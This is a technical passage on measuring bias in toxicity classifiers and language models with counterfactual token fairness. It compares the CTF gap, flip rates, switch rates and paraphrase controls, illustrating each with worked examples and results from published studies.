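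Bauer and colleagues published enough detail to show the effect in a real classifier. They tested a Dutch hate speech model on their short phrases and compared labels instead of scores, so their gap is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different labels. Before any retraining, the overall figure was 0.24, the average of 0.36 for non-toxic phrases and 0.11 for toxic ones. The kinds of identity term differed far more:

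| Kind of term | Non-toxic phrases | Toxic phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Sexuality | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Religion | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Nationality | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Skin colour | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Gender | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Age | 0.03 | 0.07 |

No row is close to 0.24. On harmless phrases, the model was highly inconsistent across religions and sexualities but nearly consistent across ages. On toxic phrases, skin colour was the main problem, and a developer who saw only the averages would not have known to check it. *Fair Enough* (2023), which surveys ways of summarising fairness results, separates two choices that a single overall figure combines: how to average across groups within a class such as "toxic", and how to then average across the classes.

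Within a sentence, the CTF gap gives every replacement term the same weight, however often people use it, and this is also a choice. For "Some people are gay", equal weights give 0.78. If "Christian" got 70% of the weight, to match how often people on some forum mentioned Christians, and the other three terms got 10% each, the result would be 0.88. In a test on real comments, the original sentences come in the proportions people wrote them, so a common term has more influence than a rare one as an original but the same influence as a replacement. In a test on templates, all terms have equal influence in both roles.

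Groups with several names also get extra weight, because the swapping rule treats each name as a separate term. Dixon and colleagues' list, for example, includes "gay", "homosexual" and "queer". Replacing "gay" with "homosexual" therefore counts as a counterfactual, even though the sentence still concerns much the same people. A difference between those two scores is worth knowing about, but it is a difference between words rather than groups.

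### Probabilities or logits

A tester could compare logits instead of scores. The choice matters because the sigmoid function is steepest at a logit of 0 and flattens on either side. A swap that raises the logit from 0 to 1 adds 0.231 to the score, while one that raises it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.011, so the first swap counts about twenty times as much in the CTF gap.

Two pairs from the worked example show the same thing:

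| Pair | Difference in score | Difference in logit |
|---|---|---|
| straight, Christian | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Jewish, Muslim | 0.18 | 0.78 |

In scores, the second difference is nine times the first. In logits they are almost equal.

This may help to explain the small gap of 0.061 on toxic template sentences. Such a sentence contains little besides an insult, so the networks probably scored most of them near 1 whichever group they named, and the score could hardly change even if a network was very sensitive to the group. Prabhakaran and colleagues found a related pattern in the comments they studied. Comments with higher original toxicity scores tended to change less, with a correlation of −0.48 between the original score and the size of the change, and they point out that this matters for CTF. The sigmoid's flatness near 1 is consistent with this finding but can't fully explain it, because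 the curve is just as flat near 0, where the changes should also have been small.

Scores are better for measuring what happens to people's comments, because a site acts on the score. Logits show more clearly how strongly the network responds to a word, including in sentences where the score barely changes. But logits exaggerate differences that don't matter in practice. Scores of 0.0001 and 0.001 are 2.3 logits apart, about as far as 0.50 and 0.91, yet no moderator would treat the first two comments differently. Logits also have no fixed scale. Doubling every logit in a classifier doubles its average logit difference without changing any labels at a threshold of 0.5, so the logit differences of two classifiers are hard to compare.

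### One name for several quantities

Researchers have used "CTF" for both versions and for others besides. Garg and colleagues average differences in probability. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals*, likewise define CTF as the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over a model's predictions. A year later the same group published a different formula. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, write:

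CTF = Σ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|, summed over all sentences and all their counterfactuals

They credit this formula to Garg and colleagues and state that g(x) is the logit. The similar formula in Garg and colleagues' paper is the penalty they add during training to make a classifier less sensitive to identity terms, a method called counterfactual logit pairing (CLP). Garg and colleagues use a different formula to measure the gap.

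Unlike an average, a sum grows with the amount of data. If a tester enters every comment twice, the sum doubles and the average stays the same. Adding terms to the list also increases the sum, even if the classifier treats all the new terms alike.

The 2021 figures appear to be averages, despite the formula. For a classifier trained on posts from the social network Gab with no correction for bias, the paper gives 1.99 on template sentences and 2.22 on stereotyped ones. A total of about 2 over a large set of sentence pairs would mean almost no difference on any of them, which is implausible for an uncorrected classifier. The figures are most likely average differences in logits, because average differences in probability can't exceed 1.

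Bauer and colleagues use the same double sum and also credit it to Garg and colleagues, but in their version g(x) is a label, and their tables again contain what must be averages. Applied to the five "Some people are ..." sentences, the different definitions give these results:

| Quantity | Where it appears | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | Garg and colleagues | 0.468 |
| Difference from the average counterfactual score | Wang and colleagues | 0.364 |
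| Average difference in label, threshold 0.5 | Bauer and colleagues | 0.40 |
| Average difference in logit | probable basis of the 2021 results | 3.72 |
| Sum of differences in logit | formula in the 2021 paper | 74.3 |

The confusion can lead to false comparisons. For uncorrected classifiers trained on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the 2020 paper gives a CTF of 0.43 on template sentences and the 2021 paper gives 1.16. Both took their templates from Dixon and colleagues. The second score is nearly three times the first, but the two are on different scales and can't be used to judge which classifier is fairer.

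### The gap beside other measures of bias

The most systematic comparison of the CTF gap with its alternatives comes from Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*. They reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology, found 26 measures that met their criteria, and showed that 22 of them are versions of three general designs:

- A pairwise comparison asks how far apart two groups are on average.
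- A background comparison sets each group against a reference, such as the whole dataset or a privileged group.
- A multi-group comparison takes the results for all groups at once and summarises their spread, for example by the range.

Sixteen of the 22 compare statistics for whole groups, and six compare versions of the same sentence. Czarnowska and colleagues classify the CTF gap as a background comparison in which the reference is the original sentence. On real comments, it therefore measures how much a comment's score would change if it named another group, not how far apart two groups are in general. If every comment in a dataset mentions gay people, for instance, the calculation never compares Muslims with Christians. Template sentences have no original, so Czarnowska and colleagues turned the gap into a pairwise comparison for their experiments, as in the ten-pair calculation above.

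They then tested three models with the 15 measures that can handle more than two groups. Two of the models classified texts as positive or negative, and the third picked out names of people, places and organisations. None was a toxicity classifier. For the two sentiment models, they wrote 60 templates for each of seven attributes, including religion, race and disability. Each template had a gap for the identity term, as in "I recently found out that Alex is ...". They found bias for most of the attributes, with the most for disability and the least for nationality.

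The CTF gap was one of 13 measures, out of 15, that did not keep the direction of a difference. The other two showed that the sentiment models rated sentences with terms for cisgender people as less positive than sentences about other gender groups. A tester who had only an unsigned gap and assumed that any bias works against minorities would have concluded the opposite.

The CTF gap did have the advantage of using probabilities. Probability-based measures detected some differences that measures using only a model's final decisions missed. For example, the three-category sentiment model (positive, neutral and negative) gave different probabilities for female and male names without always changing its decision. A statistical test showed that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000003).

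A measure that combines positive and negative sentences can hide which of the two a bias affects. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore added versions of three probability-based measures, including the CTF gap, that use only sentences of one true class. Using another of the three measures separately for each class, they found that the two-category sentiment model's differences for gender terms occurred only in positive sentences. Garg and colleagues' separate results for toxic and non-toxic comments serve the same purpose.

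The comparison favours the gap's design on two other points. Czarnowska and colleagues argue that a measure should not grow merely because the tester includes more groups. Two influential measures from Dixon and colleagues' work do grow, because they add up the differences for all groups without dividing by the number of groups. Garg and colleagues' formula divides, although the double sum that later papers attribute to them does not. Czarnowska and colleagues also warn against ratios, which can hide the size of a difference. "Some people are Christian" has twice the score of "Some people are straight", and "Some people are gay" has about twice the score of "Some people are Muslim", but the first difference is 0.02 and the second is 0.52.

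A small gap can still reflect a consistent bias. For nationality, the measures gave low values, but significance tests indicated that neither sentiment model was likely to treat all groups of countries equally (p = 0.016 for one model and far lower for the other). A significance test checks whether a difference is systematic and the gap measures its size, so neither can replace the other. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend using at least one measure based on probabilities and one based on decisions, possibly with a significance test, and reporting results for each group where possible.

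## Two thresholds: the tolerance and the cut-off for a label

A low CTF gap doesn't show that a classifier satisfies CTF. Garg and colleagues define CTF with a tolerance, ε, and their definition contains no average:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε, for every sentence x and every x′ in Φ(x)

This is a worst-case condition, so a single pair that differs by more than ε violates it. Among the five "Some people are ..." sentences, the largest difference is 0.96, between "gay" and "straight". The classifier therefore meets the condition on those sentences only if ε is at least 0.96, which would permit almost any difference in score. Its CTF gap on the same sentences is 0.468.

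The tolerance is easy to confuse with the decision threshold, c, because both are numbers between 0 and 1. The tolerance is the largest difference allowed between two scores, while the decision threshold is the score at which a site starts to label comments toxic.

### What the average implies about the tolerance

Garg and colleagues never choose a value for ε. They report gaps and leave open how large a difference would be acceptable. Their definition also covers every possible sentence, while a tester can only try some, so one bad pair proves that a classifier fails but a million good pairs don't prove that it passes. (Blindness is an exception. If the classifier sees the same placeholder for every listed term, single-word swaps can't change the score.)

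A gap larger than ε also proves that a model fails, because the gap is an average difference and at least one pair must then differ by more than ε. The ten uncorrected networks had an average gap of 0.140 on non-toxic comments, so at least one of them fails at any tolerance below 0.14.

When the average is smaller than ε, Markov's inequality limits how common the exceptions can be. Suppose a share p of the pairs differ by t or more. Those pairs alone add at least p × t to the average, and the remaining pairs can't add less than zero, so:

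p ≤ CTF gap / t

Garg and colleagues trained ten networks with CLP, their penalty on logit differences, and measured an average gap of 0.012 on non-toxic comments. With t = 0.1, the inequality gives 0.012 / 0.1 = 0.12, so at most 12% of pairs can differ by 0.1 or more. The pairs are weighted as in the gap, so that every comment counts equally. The limit applies to the ten networks together, so a single network could exceed it.

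The true share could be anything from zero to 12%, and serious bias is possible even if the share is much smaller. If each of the 35 main terms is the original term equally often, the pairs that involve any one term make up 5.7% of the total (2/35). A network could score that term 0.21 higher than all the others in every sentence and still have a gap of 0.012.

For the uncorrected networks, the upper limit at t = 0.1 is 140%, which is useless, but a similar argument gives a minimum. No difference can exceed 1, so at least (0.140 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 4.4% of their pairs differ by more than 0.1.

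A tester who cares about the tolerance needs to look at the largest differences directly. *On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing* (2022) takes the maximum difference between any two groups' predicted scores instead of the mean. With text, however, one faulty swap, such as "go gay home", can determine that maximum. A faulty swap has less effect on the share of pairs that differ by more than a stated ε.

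### When a difference changes the label

A flip occurs when c is above the lower of the two scores and no higher than the higher one. Two pairs with the same difference can therefore have different consequences:

| Scores | Difference | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.10 | flip | no flip |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.10 | no flip | flip |

A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine learning library, reports that Perspective API once gave "I am a lesbian" a toxicity score of 0.51 and "I am a man" a score of 0.2. A site with a cut-off of 0.5 would label only the first comment toxic. If the site raised its cut-off to 0.52, it would label neither comment toxic, although the classifier would be as biased as before.

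The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two sentences get different labels. At any single cut-off, it can differ greatly from the gap. If every pair scored 0.499 and 0.501, the flip rate at 0.5 would be 100% and the gap only 0.002. If every pair scored 0 and 0.49, the flip rate at 0.5 would be zero and the gap 0.49.

A small tolerance still allows flips, but only for comments that score close to the cut-off. Suppose a classifier satisfies CTF with ε = 0.05 and a site uses a cut-off of 0.5. A comment that scores below 0.45 or above 0.55 can't flip, because no swap moves its score far enough. One way for the site to choose ε is to count how many of its comments score within ε of the cut-off and decide whether it can accept that many labels that could depend on the group named.

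### The gap as an average over all cut-offs

The gap and the flip rate have an exact relationship. Take a pair with scores of 0.28 and 0.46, and suppose that a site picks its cut-off at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The labels differ only if the cut-off falls between 0.28 and 0.46. That interval covers 0.18 of the scale, so the probability of a flip is 0.18. In general, the probability is |f(x) − f(x′)|. Averaging over all pairs, with FR(c) for the flip rate at cut-off c, gives:

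CTF gap = ∫ FR(c) dc, from c = 0 to c = 1

The five sentences confirm it. Their scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.28, 0.46 and 0.98, so the flip rate changes only at those points:

| Cut-off | Sentences labelled toxic | Flip rate | Width of interval | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.02 | 5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 0.04 to 0.28 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.144 |
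| 0.28 to 0.46 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.108 |
| 0.46 to 0.98 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.208 |
| above 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.468, the CTF gap.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use a more general version of this result in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They studied a language model that can continue the same prompt in different ways, so each prompt has a distribution of scores for how positive the continuations are. At any cut-off, the share of continuations scoring above it may differ between two prompts. The average size of this difference over all cut-offs equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that one prompt's scores would have to move to match the other's. If each prompt had only one possible score, this distance would be |f(x) − f(x′)|. The distance was 0.13 between 1,000 continuations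 of a prompt about a baker and 1,000 continuations of the same prompt about an accountant.

Huang and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on one cut-off, because users may set their own or the developer may not know the cut-off during training. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, give the same reason in the case of lending, where a bank may choose its cut-off after building the model. They apply the identity to the score distributions of two groups of applicants.

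They also point out that the result changes if a developer rescales the scores, even when the rescaling keeps them in the same order. Squaring the five scores, for example, lowers the gap from 0.468 to 0.426. But a site that also squared its cut-off, from 0.5 to 0.25, would give every sentence the same label as before. Franks and Miroshnikov describe an alternative that avoids this problem by weighting the cut-offs according to how densely the scores lie around them.

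Weighting all cut-offs equally is also unrealistic. A deployed system uses one cut-off or a few, and hardly any site would delete every comment that scored above 0.1. Yet in the table, cut-offs up to 0.28 contribute 0.152 of the 0.468 gap, about a third.

### Early evidence from names

Prabhakaran and colleagues measured both kinds of change in 2019, in the test with controversial people's names described earlier. They tested a sentiment model as well as the toxicity model. The comments they used had at most 50 words each and came from Reddit, the forums of the fitness site Fitocracy, and the Facebook posts of politicians and other public figures, where users had left them as replies. They replaced pronouns rather than existing names because comments that already contained particular names would have reflected the culture those names came from. They judged how controversial a person was by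 how often Wikipedia users edited that person's page.

They defined four measures:

- Score sensitivity is the average signed change in score when a given name replaces the pronoun.
- Score deviation is the standard deviation of a comment's scores across all the names, averaged over comments.
- Score range is a comment's highest score minus its lowest across the names, averaged over comments.
- Label distance compares the set of comments labelled toxic with the pronoun and the set labelled toxic with a name. It is the share of comments in either set that are not in both, averaged over names.

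Score sensitivity showed which names the toxicity model associated with toxicity. On the Reddit comments, politicians and actors tended to raise scores more than musicians and athletes did. The other two score measures varied little between sources:

| Measure | Facebook, politicians | Facebook, public figures | Reddit | Fitocracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, score range | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
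| Sentiment, score range | 0.360 | 0.420 | 0.376 | 0.364 |
| Toxicity, score deviation | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Sentiment, score deviation | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.071 |

Of these measures, score range is the closest to the tolerance, because a comment's range is the smallest ε that would cover all its named versions. On average, a comment needed a tolerance of a little over 0.1. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the sentiment model was much more sensitive to names than the toxicity model. Part of that difference arises because sentiment scores ran from −1 to +1 and toxicity scores from 0 to 1. Halving the sentiment figures to allow for this reduces the sentiment model's range from 3.5 times the toxicity model's to about 1.7 times.

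A standard deviation of 0.025 or less means that two randomly chosen names typically gave scores less than 0.04 apart, so a CTF gap between names would have looked small. But the label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the cut-off. Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret this to mean that roughly 10–40% of the comments labelled toxic could flip.

Label distance leaves out every comment that is non-toxic in both versions, so it can be much higher than the flip rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments are labelled toxic with the pronoun, 50 with a name, and 40 with both. Then 60 comments are labelled toxic in at least one version and 20 of them flip, which gives a label distance of 0.33 (20/60) and a flip rate of 2% (20/1,000).

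Prabhakaran and colleagues found that scores changed less in comments that were more toxic to begin with (the correlation of −0.48 mentioned earlier), yet label distance stayed large at high cut-offs. This may be because few comments score above a high cut-off, so a few flips can affect a large share of them.

Some of the changes may have been justified. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should have very different sentiment scores. They argue that trends across a collection of comments still indicate bias if the comments use names in varied contexts.

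### Flip rates in current use

TensorFlow's fairness tools report an overall flip rate and a separate rate for each direction. The counting function, TensorFlow's *def flip_count()*, accepts a list of cut-offs, so a developer can see how the number of flips depends on c. TensorFlow's *Counterfactual Logit Pairing* (2023) tells developers to measure the flip rate before and after training a classifier with CLP, although Garg and colleagues, who developed the method for text classifiers, judged it by the gap. TensorFlow's *Using Counterfactual Logit Pairing* recommends "a more continuous metric" for anyone interested in the score itself.

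The toxicity tutorial deletes 50 mostly gendered words from comments instead of swapping them, so "I am a gay man" becomes "I am a man". It reports flip rates of about 13% for comments about women and 14% for comments about men, compared with 8% overall. It also reports that CLP reduced the rates for women and men to about 1.3% and 1.4%.

These figures are doubtful. The code for the first evaluation sets the counterfactual prediction field to "toxicity", which holds the human label. The 8% therefore appears to be the share of comments on which the classifier disagreed with the human raters. The code for the second evaluation specifies no counterfactual field, so the two sets of figures may not measure the same thing.

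Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues (2024), in *The Matrix Reloaded*, organise flips in a table like the one that statisticians use for true and false positives, with the original prediction in place of the correct answer. They derive two directional measures from it. For a toxicity classifier, where "positive" means toxic, these are:

- Positive switch rate: of the pairs whose original is non-toxic, the share in which the counterfactual is toxic.
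- Negative switch rate: of the pairs whose original is toxic, the share in which the counterfactual is non-toxic.

The five sentences, each with four counterfactuals, give these results:

| Cut-off | Flip rate | Positive switch rate | Negative switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier labels only "Some people are gay" as toxic, and all four swaps change that label to non-toxic. Pinto and colleagues recommend calculating the switch rates separately for each group to find out which group a classifier treats worse. Their advice on interpreting the rates assumes that a positive prediction is welcome, as in a loan approval. A toxic label is unwelcome, so the advice has to be reversed. A high negative switch rate for comments about gay people is a sign of bias against gay people, because the classifier stops labelling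 those comments as toxic when they name another group instead.

Much of the research that uses switch rates concerns tables of personal data rather than text. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) tested three classifiers that predict whether a defendant in Florida will reoffend within two years. The classifiers received facts such as prior convictions, but not the defendant's race. Valério and colleagues used causal models to estimate what those facts would have been if a white defendant had been Black. Among white defendants originally predicted not to reoffend, the prediction switched for between 26.5% and 42.2%, depending on the classifier.

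The names of these measures are not standardised. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) calls the overall switch rate "counterfactual disparity". TensorFlow has another metric called FlipRate, which compares two models' predictions for the same text. AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)* compares each person with the most similar real people in another group, without editing anything.

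Some flip rates also count sentences instead of pairs. In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) report both kinds. They asked six language models whether 8,243 political statements were true or false, in three versions that gave the speaker a neutral, male or female job title, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" or "Assemblywoman". Between two versions, the verdict changed for 5.8% to 23.6% of statements, depending on the model and the pair of titles. Across all three versions, 9.8% to 35.1% of statements had some disagreement. The higher figures don't show additional bias, because when three true-or-false verdicts disagree, exactly two of the three pairs differ, so the share of statements with any disagreement is always 1.5 times the average pairwise rate. Lohia's flip rate also counts any disagreement.

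### Labels that vary by themselves

The language models in that experiment returned only "TRUE" or "FALSE", so Chalehchaleh and colleagues could not calculate a gap between scores. They ran each model five times with its default settings, which usually include some randomness. Such a model can give different verdicts on the same prompt, so some of the flips may have had nothing to do with gender.

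Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this effect in language models that make decisions about patients, such as whether to admit them. When they ran their main model repeatedly on identical cases, its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

They also worked out how much a real group effect adds. Suppose a model answers "toxic" with probability p for one version of a sentence and q for the other, and the tester runs each version once. The expected flip rate is:

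p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

Half the term in square brackets is the model's average disagreement with itself. The difference between the groups is squared, so its effect on the flip rate is easy to miss. With p = 0.45 and q = 0.55, the expected flip rate is 50.5%, of which 49.5 points come from self-disagreement and only 1 point from the difference between the groups. A flip rate no higher than the self-disagreement is therefore not evidence of fairness. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing whether flips go in one direction more often than chance would explain, though this test can miss effects that cancel across cases. A conventional toxicity classifier returns the same score each time for the same text, so it has no self-disagreement.

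### Choosing between the gap and the flip rate

The flip rate is the better measure when a system acts automatically at a known cut-off. If a site deletes every comment that scores 0.7 or more, the flip rate at 0.7 is the share of tested swaps that would change whether the comment stayed up. The flip rate is also the only option when a system returns labels without scores. Directional rates are worth adding when one kind of change does more harm, such as when a swap causes a harmless comment to be labelled toxic and deleted.

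The gap is better when the cut-off is unknown, likely to change or different for each user. Perspective's developers could not know every cut-off that its client sites used. The gap also suits sites that use scores to decide which comments moderators see first, because a changed score can move a comment in the queue even if its label stays the same. And it can detect bias that a flip rate misses. In an example from Pinto and colleagues, a group's scores fall from 90% to 55% in the counterfactual versions, but no labels flip at a cut-off of 50%.

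For such cases, they propose taking the square root of the average squared difference, which gives large differences more weight than the CTF gap does. This measure separates the two classifiers from the earlier example that shared a CTF gap of 0.05. The classifier with small differences on every pair gets 0.05, and the one with large differences on a tenth of the pairs gets 0.16.

Testers can also report both kinds of measure. For software that ranks job applicants, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) gives the average change in an applicant's score and the share of applicants who move on or off the shortlist. The shortlist's cut-off is a rank rather than a fixed score, so whether an applicant flips also depends on how close the other applicants' scores are. For a toxicity classifier, a graph of the flip rate at every cut-off would show both measures, since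 the area under the curve is the CTF gap.

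## How much of the gap is ordinary sensitivity to wording

Both the CTF gap and the flip rate count every change in a classifier's output that follows a swap, whatever caused it. "Gay" and "straight" refer to different groups, but they also differ in how common they are, in their other meanings and in the words that usually appear beside them, and a classifier may react to any of these differences. It may also react to edits that have nothing to do with groups, such as replacing "some people" with "certain people". A gap above zero therefore doesn't show by itself that a classifier is sensitive to social groups.

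### Noise that cannot cancel out

Suppose a classifier is indifferent to groups, but changing any word moves its score a little, up in some sentences and down in others. Let the differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, σ, of 0.05. Over thousands of pairs, the signed differences average out to about zero. The absolute differences can't cancel, and their expected average is:

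σ × √(2/π) = 0.05 × 0.798 ≈ 0.04

Even without any bias, the classifier would have a CTF gap of 0.04 because its scores vary with wording. This variation occurs even if a classifier always gives the same text the same score. Testing more sentences would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

Subtracting 0.04 from the measured gap doesn't give the group effect either. The next table shows what happens if the same classifier also scores one group higher than another by a constant amount.

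| Constant group effect | Expected gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.02 | 0.043 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 |

An effect of 0.05, as large as the noise, raises the gap by only 0.018. The gap is close to the true effect only when the effect is much larger than the noise.

Ordinary sensitivity to wording matters most for classifiers with small gaps. Noise alone could produce the gap of 0.468 from the "Some people are ..." sentences only if its standard deviation were about 0.59, which is implausible for a one-word edit to a harmless sentence. For Garg and colleagues' gap of 0.140 for uncorrected networks, the standard deviation would have to be 0.18. For the gap of 0.012 they measured after training with CLP, it would have to be only 0.015, and an ordinary change of wording could easily move a score that much. The difference between two corrected classifiers with gaps of 0.012 and 0.010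 may therefore have nothing to do with groups.

The noise floor also depends on how the tester summarises the scores. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by language-model agents, takes the highest score minus the lowest across six groups and compares this range with a noise floor for the same number of versions. If the noise in each version's score is independent and makes two versions differ by 0.04 on average, the expected range across six is about 0.09. The CTF gap is an average over pairs, so a longer list of terms doesn't raise its noise floor in this way.

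### Paraphrases as a control

Yang and colleagues proposed a test for this problem in May 2026, for language models rather than toxicity classifiers. They draw on causal inference to argue that the question "How does the patient's gender affect the model's diagnosis?" has a single answer only if every way of changing the gender has the same effect, a condition statisticians call treatment variation irrelevance. There is no reason to expect this condition to hold for text, because a tester can change "male" to "female" in a list of facts or swap the pronouns throughout, and a model may respond differently to each. Every edit changes both the group and the words that express it, so the tester sees only their combined effect.

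Yang and colleagues don't try to separate the two within one edit. They ask whether the group edit changes the output more than a harmless edit of the same size does:

1. Change the group in the original text and calculate the share of tokens that this alters.
2. Have a language model (they used GPT-5.2) paraphrase the original, keeping the meaning and altering about the same share of tokens. It gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target.
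3. Run the tested model on the original, the group edit and the paraphrase.
4. Test statistically whether the group edit changed the output more than the paraphrase did.

One of their texts is a message from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the message's 58 tokens. The matching paraphrase also changes one token, turning "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache". As a simpler control, they add an irrelevant sentence before the original message, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

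The flip rate depends on how much of the text a paraphrase changes. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. A small group edit would therefore look harmless when compared with a heavy paraphrase, and a large edit would look like bias when compared with a light one.

They compared the outputs with five measures. The flip rate, mutual information and the phi coefficient use only the model's final answers. The other two, Kullback–Leibler divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence, compare the probabilities behind the answers. For probabilities P and Q over the possible answers, with M as the average of the two, these are:

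KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log(P(k) / Q(k)), summed over every answer k

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer doesn't flip, but the change still shows up in the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1) and in the absolute difference used in the CTF gap (0.10).

For the two divergences, the researchers subtracted each prompt's paraphrase result from its group-edit result and used a t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero. For the other three measures, they resampled the prompts at least 1,000 times and checked how often the group edit had the larger effect. In simulations, the divergences detected real effects far more often than the measures based on final answers.

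### How often a group swap beat a paraphrase

The simplest experiment used 919 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset. Yang and colleagues removed questions where gender was clinically relevant, then tested two models derived from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Flips, gender swap | Flips, paraphrase | p, flips | p, Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 | 0.29 |
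| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

A flip rate of 14.9% is only about seven more flipped answers than the paraphrases caused, though on its own it looks like serious sensitivity to gender. The larger model reacted more to gender than to paraphrases, but most of its flips also had a counterpart in the paraphrase condition.

They then returned to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. The MedPerturb paper had reported that language models were sensitive to gender and writing style. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. With four kinds of edit and five measures, this gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, and all five concerned the smaller model's reaction to "colourful" writing with exclamations and words like "really". None of the 60 tests of swapping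 or removing gender was significant.

None of the 60 tests detected a gender effect, but this is limited evidence that there isn't one. The five measures describe the same answers, so the tests overlap heavily. The smaller model also answered "yes" to one of the questions for 99 of the 100 patients, and in simulations with answers that lopsided, mutual information and the phi coefficient never detected an effect, however large. The divergences didn't have this weakness and also found no gender effect, but 100 patients are too few to rule out a small one.

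The method can detect a strong effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped the answer more often than paraphrasing did, by 84 percentage points in the smaller model and 96 in the larger one. Adding a year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer, had almost no effect.

Results were more ambiguous on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people. Yang and colleagues took 70 scenarios about a white 60-year-old man and changed his gender, race or age in 14 ways. In the larger Llama model, describing the man as Black raised the log-odds (logit) of "yes" by 1.00 on average. But in both models, none of the 14 changes had an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase.

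These tests compared the size of the changes and ignored their direction. Suppose that changing the race always raises the log-odds by 1, while paraphrases raise or lower them by 1 at random. Both kinds of edit shift the log-odds by the same amount, so a test of size finds no difference between them, even though only the race edit consistently favours one answer. To rule this out, a tester would also have to compare the average signed changes.

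A signed average also needs a control, because a harmless paraphrase can push scores consistently one way, for example by making a text more formal. Yang and colleagues repeated Q-Pain, a 2021 study of pain treatment, with the old model GPT-2 Large. They compared the probability of refusing treatment between 28 pairs of demographic groups and found five significant differences. Matched paraphrases shifted the probability significantly in 18 of the 28 comparisons, including four of those five.

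### Measuring direction with a regression

The clearest group effect appeared in a test of occupational biographies. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, half of them women, and asked which profession each person had. They swapped the gendered words and fitted this regression:

Δᵢ = β × dᵢ + εᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the log-odds of "professor" for the swapped biography minus the log-odds for its paraphrase. The direction, dᵢ, is +1 for a swap from male to female and −1 for the reverse, and εᵢ is the part of Δᵢ that the direction doesn't explain. The coefficient, β, was about −0.5 for both models, much further from zero than chance would plausibly produce. Swapping a biography from male to female therefore lowered the log-odds of "professor", and the reverse swap raised them.

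Using swaps in both directions removes any effect that all swaps share. Suppose every swap lowers the log-odds by 0.3 because it makes the text slightly odd, and being female lowers them by 0.5. Swaps to female then change the log-odds by −0.8 and swaps to male by +0.2. With equal numbers of each, β is (−0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = −0.5, which is the effect of being female alone.

In the larger model, gender swaps flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did. The bias is real and consistent, but it rarely changed the answer in this task because the models were usually very confident, and a shift of 0.5 in log-odds barely changes a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. A CTF gap would have been close to zero for the same reason.

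### What carries over to toxicity classifiers

None of these percentages applies to the networks that Garg and colleagues trained. Those were much smaller models that scored comments of at most ten tokens, and their sensitivity to paraphrases may have been higher or lower. The comparison itself does carry over. For each comment x, a tester needs a counterfactual, x′, and a harmless rewording, x″, and can then average:

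|f(x) − f(x′)| − |f(x) − f(x″)|

An average clearly above zero shows that swapping groups moves the score more than rewording does. An average near zero doesn't show that the classifier is unbiased, since larger changes may hide a small but consistent group effect. The average can also be negative. For example, a classifier that replaces all identity terms with a placeholder has a CTF gap of zero but may still react to paraphrases. The paraphrase result is therefore a point of comparison, not a minimum that every gap must exceed.

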